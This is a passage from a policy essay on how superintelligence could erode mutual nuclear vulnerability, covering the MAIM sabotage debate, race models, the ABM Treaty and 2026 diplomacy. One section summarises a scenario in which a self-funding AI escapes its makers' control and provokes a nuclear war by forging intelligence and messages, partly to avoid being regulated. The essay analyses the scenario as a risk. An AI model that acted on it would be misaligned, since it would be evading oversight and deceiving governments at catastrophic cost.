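Dispersal is faster. A state can send launchers out of their garrisons and submarines to sea within hours or days. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States moved bombers to civilian airports. The rival may not be able to tell whether the state is preparing to survive an attack or to launch one. Dispersal is also hard to keep up. A navy that normally keeps one of its four missile submarines at sea might send out three in a crisis, but all three would then need maintenance at about the same time. Its leaders might feel they had to settle the crisis before the submarines came home.

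A state could instead put its forces on faster alert and adopt launch on warning. Suppose each of two states has one serious false alarm every five years, and its leaders have a 1 in 100 chance each time of mistaking it for an attack. The mistake does no harm if they wait for explosions before retaliating, but if both states launch on warning, there is nearly a 10 per cent chance that one of them will start a nuclear war by mistake within 25 years.

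A state that feared losing its leaders could also delegate launch authority, as the United States did in the 1950s. If 20 commanders each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly using nuclear weapons in a crisis, the combined risk would be about 2 per cent. Delegating the decision to a machine would be more extreme, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to do it. It argues that the real risks are arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of machines.

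Attacking the rival's satellites is the most dangerous of these reactions. A state that thinks radar satellites are following its launchers may want to disable those satellites before a war starts. Jamming them would work only temporarily, and destroying one is plainly an act of war. A constellation of hundreds would also be too large to shoot down one satellite at a time, but one nuclear explosion in orbit could disable a great many. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use in space, which Russia denied. Such an explosion might also disable some of the satellites that the victim uses for warning and communications. The victim might well conclude that a nuclear attack on its territory was next.

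A threatened state can build silos and decoys if it has ten years' notice, but with only a week it can only disperse its forces, raise their alert level, delegate launch authority or attack. A sudden AI lead would therefore tend to provoke these more dangerous reactions, even from a cautious government.

### What is behind China's build-up?

SIPRI's estimate of China's stockpile rose from 290 warheads in 2019 to 620 in January 2026. Commercial satellite images revealed China's three new silo fields in 2021. The Chinese government says it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level its security requires, and it has not explained why it needs so many silos.

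Outside experts disagree about why China is expanding its nuclear arsenal. Henrik Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Langset Trøan concluded from Chinese-language sources in 2023 that Beijing was mainly responding to what it saw as a growing American threat. In 2024, Tong Zhao, a Carnegie Endowment scholar, put more weight on politics, arguing that Chinese leaders believe a larger arsenal will persuade the United States to accept China's rise. Some American officials fear that China wants to deter the United States from intervening in a war over Taiwan.

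The silos fit the first explanation fairly well, because even the empty ones would use up an attacker's warheads. But the missiles in the others would also help China intimidate its opponents, so China may have several motives, and the silos can't show which matters most.

Superintelligence is unlikely to have been China's original reason for building the silos, which it must have planned by 2020. If fear of American sensors and missile defences did play a large part, China reacted long before those systems could have disarmed it. In 2023 a bipartisan commission set up by Congress recommended changes to American nuclear forces, partly in response to China's build-up.

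### Would states attack a rival's AI programme?

A threatened state could also try to stop its rival from getting a superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that rivals would sabotage any project that seemed likely to give one country dominance through AI, and that the fear of sabotage would discourage every country from seeking it. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with MAD.

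Oscar Delaney reviewed the debate for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, assumes for simplicity that the United States is ahead, and breaks the argument into three claims:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI.
2. China will therefore attack American AI development and delay it by at least six months.
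3. The United States will back down instead of risking a world war.

Delaney thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose its power. The main reason for doubt is that an early ASI might fail to disable dozens of China's warheads. A Chinese government that trusted its second strike would have much less reason to attack American data centres, so MAIM depends partly on the fear that mutual vulnerability is ending.

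The gap between the United States and China might also stay small. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could steal an American model. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a lead of a few months could become enormous once AI did all the research on its own successors, a process they call an intelligence recursion. They add that no state can base its security on the hope that this won't happen.

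China's leaders don't seem to expect to lose their second strike to superintelligence so far. Michael Mazarr of RAND reports in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, according to most accounts, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Karl Mueller suggests that China might even be content to let the Americans build superintelligence first and then copy them, in which case sabotaging the American effort would work against China's own plan.

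In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that China could see the danger in time. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more and is much harder to see. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed much less computing power than its American rivals. False alarms are dangerous too, because Washington might sabotage a Chinese chip stockpile meant only for an ordinary cloud-computing service. Arnold also describes a version of Schelling's spiral, in which each side attacks because it expects the other to.

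In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that the proposal is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but need something like inspections to know when to make the threat. He adds that progress towards automated research is gradual, so a country could keep taking small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack.

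Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion would probably take months and involve a huge number of AIs working without people, which a rival could detect. They also argue that deterrence can work without a precise limit. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be. This is true, but a failure of the American power grid would be obvious, whereas people outside a laboratory might not notice when its AI stopped needing human researchers.

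Delaney lists ways China could attack, from cyberattacks and hired saboteurs to assassinations, missile strikes and nuclear explosions high above the United States, which would wreck electronics across the country. He estimates about a 60 per cent chance that China would cause a six-month delay if it expected to lose its power. Wildeford and Delaney warn that the United States might retaliate severely, and that Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

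Hendrycks and Khoja think starting with small attacks would reduce this danger, because each step would show how serious China was and leave time to negotiate. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and neither did Iraq when Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. Ukraine has struck drone and missile plants inside nuclear-armed Russia, but Russia had already invaded it, whereas China would be attacking a country with which it was at peace.

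Abecassis expects sabotage to do little more than delay an AI project, because a company can restart a damaged training run from an earlier saved copy. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but neither stopped the other. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

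Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, and that the supply of advanced chips is fragile. Protecting everything would also slow the leader down. Delaney mentions a simpler trick. China could just claim to have hidden malicious code in an American model, and the Pentagon would no longer dare to use the model for anything important.

Delay may be worth more than Abecassis allows. If the United States is about eight months ahead, as its own testers have estimated, sabotage that delayed it by six months would remove most of its lead. But China would gain this advantage only if it escaped similar sabotage, and the United States would have good reason to respond in kind.

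Delaney gives about a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. He thinks most Americans care much more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world. But American leaders might not want to look weak, and they would be much less willing to stop if China kept racing. Multiplying the three estimates gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

or about a one in four chance that MAIM would seriously slow AI development. The result is sensitive to the inputs. If each estimate were ten percentage points higher, it would be 39 per cent, and if each were ten points lower, 15 per cent.

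Covert sabotage seems quite likely, because intelligence agencies already hack their rivals and can deny it. Open strikes on American or Chinese soil seem much less likely as long as both countries can retaliate. Russia may be more dangerous here than China because its AI is weaker. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a state with weak AI might prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their models.

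### The "suicide region"

One might hope that fear of an AI disaster would slow the race, much as fear of nuclear war restrains nuclear states. The finance scholar David Tan built a model in which it doesn't. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), two states race to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the AGI is safe and the winner gains a prize *V*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, which costs each side *D*. If the loser gets none of the prize, the expected results are:

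Deploying first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Letting the rival deploy: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, no matter how large *D* is.

Suppose an AGI is 80 per cent likely to be safe. A safe AGI is worth 100 to the state that deploys it first, an unsafe one causes a catastrophe in which each state loses 1,000, and the deploying state loses 10 either way. A state then expects −130 from deploying first and −200 from letting its rival deploy, so each rushes to deploy although it expects to end up worse off than if neither had. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region", which grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

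A nuclear standoff is different because a state that waits can expect peace. If the numbers stay the same but *π* is now the chance that a first strike succeeds, striking is still worth −130, while waiting is worth zero. A larger *D* makes the case for waiting stronger.

In this model, a government can have reason to race even if it sincerely believes that the race is dangerous. Tan adds that a government which thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to go first, and that this reason grows with the size of the possible disaster. But the result assumes that if one side waits, the other deploys. If each side could be sure the other would wait, each would get zero instead of −130. Tan's model starts with the race already under way. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), whose work Tan acknowledges, studied the earlier choice of whether to race and found that mutual restraint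 can be stable if the expected catastrophe outweighs the advantage of being first.

Tan also assumes that the winner dominates the loser completely, which would require overcoming the loser's nuclear weapons. In the example, if a surviving second strike let the loser keep 45 per cent of the prize, deploying first would be worth −166 and letting the rival deploy would be worth −164, so neither state would want to go first. The race is most dangerous if leaders believe that superintelligence will end mutual vulnerability.

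### Riding out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose an alternative to states threatening each other's AI projects. In nuclear strategy, a state rides out an attack if it absorbs the blow before retaliating, instead of launching on warning. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to prepare for AGI similarly, by making its AI industry harder to cripple and developing ways to counter an opponent's new AI-enabled weapons. Rather than trying to win the AGI race or slow it down, the United States would aim to avoid disaster whoever leads and to keep as many options as possible open to its leaders.

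Karl Mueller's earlier chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues describes how a country could protect its AI industry. It could hide or harden facilities, shoot down incoming missiles, and keep enough spare capacity to survive any single loss. The country would have to pay for most of this in advance, and an attacker could look for whatever remained unprotected. Threatening retaliation might be cheaper, but it works poorly against untraceable sabotage.

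Mazarr makes a similar proposal and adds a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. He objects that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to strike first at any time. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on preemption and say that critics shouldn't judge it by the standards of retaliation. That answers a complaint about the analogy with MAD, but it does little to show that constant readiness to attack would be stable.

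One weakness of rideout is that a data centre that survives an attack might go on to design weapons that threaten the other side's submarines, whereas a surviving submarine protects its owner without threatening them. China could see a heavily protected American AI project as preparation for a bid for dominance, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid that kind of protection. Preparing to counter an opponent's new weapons seems easier to justify, because it reduces a state's own fear without protecting the project that worries its rival.

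### An AI that provokes a war between others

Strategists call a war between two nuclear states catalytic if a third party deliberately causes it. They have usually imagined this third party as a small nuclear power, an ally that wants a stronger country's help, or a terrorist group. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda (2026) adds an AI acting on its own. He considers a system that earns money to pay for its own computing power and so no longer depends on the people who made it. Such a system would be much harder to shut down than a model in one company's data centre.

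Such an AI would not need access to nuclear weapons. In one of Panda's scenarios, it poses online as an independent analyst of a country's missiles and builds an excellent record. During a crisis, it publishes fake evidence that the country has moved warheads to a forward base. The country's rival trusts the source and raises its alert level. The AI could also forge messages between governments, or pay a militia to start fighting on a disputed border.

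A superintelligence could cause a nuclear war without wanting one. If two governments were planning to regulate the computers it runs on, it might provoke a crisis between them as a distraction. A mistake about how far the crisis would escalate could then lead to war.

These scenarios are speculative. An intelligence agency would normally use its own satellites to check a report of moved warheads, and two governments that trusted their second strikes would have time to talk. A fake report would be far more dangerous if one of them already feared a disarming attack. Finding the AI behind it might not end the crisis, because a frightened government could suspect that its rival was controlling the AI.

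## What could keep mutual vulnerability in place?

Governments have ways to protect mutual vulnerability, but some critics want them to defend their populations instead, and others want them to abolish nuclear weapons.

### Should anyone want to keep it?

The main argument for keeping mutual vulnerability is that the alternatives are worse, even for someone who dislikes living under the threat of retaliation. The most likely alternative is a world in which one state is safe and the others are at its mercy. Before that happened, frightened governments would probably disperse their missiles, delegate launch authority or strike first.

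Advocates of damage limitation and missile defence answer that deterrence may fail anyway, through an accident or a reckless ruler. In the early 1970s the strategist Donald Brennan used the acronym MAD to mock the idea that a government should deliberately leave its own people exposed. President Reagan asked in 1983 whether it would not be better to save lives than to avenge them. Colin Gray and Keith Payne had argued in 1980 that an American president could not credibly threaten nuclear war to protect European allies unless the United States could survive one. They hoped that counterforce and defences together could hold American deaths to about 20 million.

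The moral argument is good, and after an accidental launch everybody would wish for a working defence. But Moscow would think that an American president who felt safe enough to start a nuclear war for Europe might also start one for other reasons. Reagan offered to share his defences with the Soviet Union, but at their 1986 summit in Reykjavik Mikhail Gorbachev told him he couldn't take the offer seriously, because the United States would not even share milking machines. Sharing a defence designed by a superintelligence would be harder still, because the other side would learn from the design how to beat it.

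Advocates of disarmament think mutual vulnerability was never safe. In July 2026, more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, nuclear experts and staff of the leading AI companies, met near Rome and issued a joint appeal, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), which rejects the idea that security can rest "indefinitely upon the reality of mutual destruction". Even a small annual risk of nuclear war accumulates if mutual vulnerability lasts indefinitely. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, the chance of a nuclear war within a century is 63 per cent. If it is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance is still about 10 per cent.

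But eliminating nuclear weapons could be dangerous. Thomas Schelling argued in 1962 that disarmed countries would still know how to build bombs and might race to rebuild them in a crisis. A large AI lead would make that race very uneven. Small arsenals are also easier to destroy. Trump told Fox News in November 2026 that "you only need about ten" nuclear weapons. If those ten were on mobile launchers and an attacker had a 97 per cent chance of destroying each, it would have a 74 per cent chance of destroying all ten.

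For the next decade or two, when a superintelligence might arrive, keeping mutual vulnerability seems better than building nationwide defences or disarming, because neither change can happen safely while one side fears a disarming strike. The advocates of disarmament may well be right over a century.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The superpowers once agreed to stay vulnerable. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country to defend only two areas, with up to 100 interceptors in each. They cut this to one area in 1974. The treaty banned missile defences in space, at sea, in the air and on mobile launchers. The Soviet Union defended Moscow, while the United States defended a missile field in North Dakota but shut the site in 1976, within months of completing it.

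Both governments had their own reasons to sign the treaty. Interceptors cost more than the warheads needed to overwhelm them, especially once missiles carried several warheads each. Many Americans did not want nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes, and Nixon's programme barely survived a Senate vote in 1969, which was tied. Moscow feared American defensive technology, which the treaty limited. Washington worried about the rapidly growing number of Soviet missiles, and a companion agreement signed the same day froze the number of missile launchers on both sides.

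Each side used its own satellites to check the other's compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. A country might build interceptors quickly and in secret, so the negotiators also restricted large radars, which are the size of an office block, take years to build and are impossible to hide. These checks worked in 1983, when American satellites spotted a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and took the radar down.

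In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty prevented him from testing and building the defences he wanted against states such as North Korea. The Soviet Union no longer existed, and Russia was too weak to impose serious consequences on the United States for leaving. Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia abandoned START II, a treaty not yet in force that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

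It is hard to say how much the ABM Treaty achieved. The world's stock of warheads kept growing for 14 years after the signing, and American and Russian arsenals kept shrinking for years after the treaty ended, so limits on defence don't determine the size of arsenals by themselves. But in 2018 Putin presented Poseidon and the Sarmat missile as answers to the American withdrawal from the treaty. In a November 2025 white paper quoted by the Arms Control Association, China accused the United States of "blurring the line between missile defense and strategic offense on purpose". The treaty probably spared both superpowers an expensive race to build defences that would not have worked. It lasted until the United States, by then the stronger side, thought a limited defence might work.

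### What a state can do by itself

The table compares the main proposals for protecting a second strike today.

| Measure | What it protects | Who must agree | Can others check compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of nuclear systems against advanced AI | Command systems, and hidden forces if the review covers them | Nobody | No need |
| Independent fallback communications | The launch order | Nobody | No need |
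| Promises not to hack command systems | Warning and the launch order | Every state with good hackers | Hardly at all |
| Limits on interceptors | Missiles that survive a first strike | Above all the United States | Fairly well on land and in orbit, poorly on ships |
| Limits on tracking satellites | Mobile launchers | States and companies with radar satellites | Their number, but not their use |
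| Submarine sanctuaries | Submarines that patrol near home | Rival navies | Only with the owner's own sensors |

In a fail-safe review, a government looks for ways its nuclear weapons could go off by accident or without permission. The European Leadership Network's *From risk to reduction* includes a proposal that France and Britain conduct such reviews regularly. The participants in Rome wanted every nuclear state to look for ways AI could manipulate its forces.

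These reviews concentrate on preventing unauthorized use. To protect a second strike, a government would also have to test whether its weapons would survive and its orders would get through. It could give its best AI the information a rival might have, such as satellite images, shipping data and stolen repair schedules, and ask it to find the government's submarines and launchers. If the AI found them, the navy and the missile crews could change their habits before a rival found them too.

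A state can use AI to test its own nuclear forces without asking permission or alarming anyone, but the test is only as good as the AI that runs it. The United States could test its own forces and perhaps Britain's. Russia or Pakistan would have to either rely on a weaker model, which might miss weaknesses that an American superintelligence would find, or reveal its nuclear secrets to a foreign model.

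A state can also build fallback communications without anyone else's consent. Austin Long, in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists, suggests that AI could help rebuild routes for launch orders after an attack had cut them. That would strengthen the main system, but a backup should not depend on the same software, since one flaw could then disable both. For some forces, the backup can be slow. If a courier takes six hours to reach a radio transmitter, the silo missiles may have been destroyed, but a submarine captain can still receive the order. A leader who knows this would have less reason to launch on warning or to delegate launch authority in advance.

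### What rivals would have to agree on

Two scholars in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts have proposed rules for cyberattacks on nuclear command systems (NC3), according to *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026). Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled attack on the other country's NC3. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants to ban AI from attacking such systems autonomously. These rules could prevent an accidental war, but a US president who wanted to disarm China could still order the attack personally.

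The Rome appeal went further and called for governments to prevent all cyber operations against NC3. Nobody could verify compliance, because no nuclear state will let inspectors search its command networks and skilled intruders leave few traces. The promise might still be worth making, because an agency that broke it would risk a scandal and so might hack these systems less often. The United States and the Soviet Union set a modest precedent in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other of signs of interference with their warning systems if this could create a risk of nuclear war. The United States and China could make a similar agreement that explicitly covered hacking.

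Interceptors are easier to count, and the American Physical Society's estimates suggest where a limit might be set. They imply that stopping one fast-burning North Korean missile would take about 1,600 orbiting interceptors, and stopping a submarine's salvo of 16 would take about 25,600. A cap of 2,000 would therefore allow a thin defence against North Korea without threatening a surviving Russian submarine's ability to retaliate.

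China might reject this cap, since even a thin defence could stop missiles fired minutes apart from scattered launchers. A cap would also have to cover ship-based interceptors, which share launch tubes with other weapons, and it would conflict with Golden Dome, the American missile defence programme.

Limits on tracking satellites look much less promising. Radar satellites also map floods, follow ships and check treaties, and private companies own many of them. A government could count another country's satellites but could not see which images that country's AI was searching for launchers. Better tracking also makes older methods of verification more dangerous. START, signed in 1991, let each side ask the other to display mobile launchers in the open so that satellites could count them. The launchers could then drive off and hide. Under continuous surveillance, an attacker could use the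 display as a starting point for following them.

In a submarine sanctuary, a navy would agree to keep its submarine-hunting forces out of waters where a rival's missile submarines patrol. Russia and China would benefit most because they keep their missile submarines near home. The defender could use its own sensors to look for intruders, and there would be no innocent explanation for any foreign attack submarine it found. But the quietest attack submarines might get in unnoticed, and their crews would know from the boundary where to search. A sanctuary also wouldn't restrict satellites overhead. It would do more to keep a naval clash from turning nuclear than to stop a determined first strike.

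Hardware that takes years to build, like the radars covered by the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, is the easiest thing to limit. Software is much harder to limit. A treaty could therefore do more to protect submarines than mobile launchers, because an attacker probably can't find submarines without new equipment, while better AI might find launchers in existing images.

### Why would the leader agree?

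A state ahead in AI would give up the most under any of these limits and needs their protection the least.

It might agree if it was unsure of staying ahead. Suppose a state has a probability *p* of ending up with a disarming capability and otherwise faces a rival that has one. Having the capability is worth *a*, and being exposed to it costs *v*. Limits that keep both sides secure are worth zero. The state should then prefer limits if

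*p* < *v* / (*a* + *v*)

If exposure hurts a state three times as much as the capability helps it, the state should want limits unless it is more than 75 per cent sure of winning the race. American leaders might be that sure. They may overestimate how much the capability would help, since a strike would be very risky and rivals often resist threats. Exposed rivals might also put their missiles on faster alert, which would endanger the leading state too.

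The leader could also get something in return for limiting its interceptors, as the United States did in 1972. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), Trump said that when he asks the Chinese to stop building nuclear weapons, they ask whether he will cut his own by 2,000. He called that "a hard thing". The United States might find it easier to limit interceptors than to cut its own arsenal in exchange for limits on Chinese warheads, though a treaty would still need the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate.

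Even a willing leader could change its mind. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, which was plenty in 2001, when a national missile defence was many years away. Suppose a threatened state needs a year to protect its forces. With six months' notice, it has 14 months if its rival needs eight months after withdrawal to build a disarming capability, but only nine if AI cuts the building time to three. The notice period would have to grow as AI made construction faster, and it would help only if the rival had not secretly started building early.

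### Diplomacy in late 2026

Governments have made the most progress on keeping humans in charge of nuclear launches. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Long calls such agreements "the lowest-hanging fruit", and Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call this one a valuable first step. But the statement covers only that decision and not the use of AI elsewhere in command systems, as RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out.

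A pledge to keep nuclear launch under human control reduces the chance that a machine starts a nuclear war by mistake, which is valuable, but it does not protect a second strike. It puts no limit on what a state may do to its rival's submarines, launchers or communications. A president could keep full authority over launch and still lose the weapons to a first strike. The attacker could also keep the pledge, since a human could order a disarming strike that AI had planned, using targets that AI had found.

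Later agreements have mostly extended the same idea. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Lonergan (*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026) notes that neither includes verification or enforcement, and regards them as confidence-building measures. The channel may also be slow. Carla Freeman, a China specialist cited by Baptista and Chen, says Chinese officials may take days to agree on a response before they talk to the United States. In February 2023 Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a suspected spy balloon.

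After the Shenzhen summit in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The declaration the two leaders signed there with Putin does not mention AI. Washington and Beijing last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and Washington broke off its dialogue with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine. The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, which is a hopeful sign.

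The Rome appeal also called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, and for nuclear states to give up launch on warning. It does not mention missile defence or the tracking of submarines and launchers. This is a serious omission because a state will be reluctant to give up launch on warning if it fears that none of its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. The participants' call for a coordinated slowdown of advanced AI might do more to preserve second-strike capabilities than their nuclear proposals, since slower progress would give threatened states time to adapt. MAIM, the proposal to deter AI projects with threats of sabotage, is meant to achieve a similar delay without an agreement.

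Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, accepts that human control is not enough. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he proposes technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. He also wants nuclear states to agree that their weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack. But a firebreak in one country's command system would not stop a rival's sensors from finding that country's weapons.

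The Federation of American Scientists recommends limits on AI in launch decisions, special testing for AI in nuclear systems, and starting with safer uses such as maintenance and finding software flaws. It also recommends better communication between AI companies and the military, and small international agreements instead of one grand treaty. It says AI may erode some countries' ability to launch a second strike, but none of its recommendations deals with this directly. Finding software flaws would help protect communications but would leave hidden forces as exposed as before.

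Perry World House has begun a project to find measures on AI and nuclear weapons that Beijing might accept. The institute doubts that Cold War treaties can be adapted to three large nuclear powers with unresolved disputes. It is more hopeful about AI because armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would apply to capabilities that will take years to mature. That is reasonable at the present pace, but an agreement designed for slow change would be much less useful if a superintelligence gave one state a decisive lead within months.
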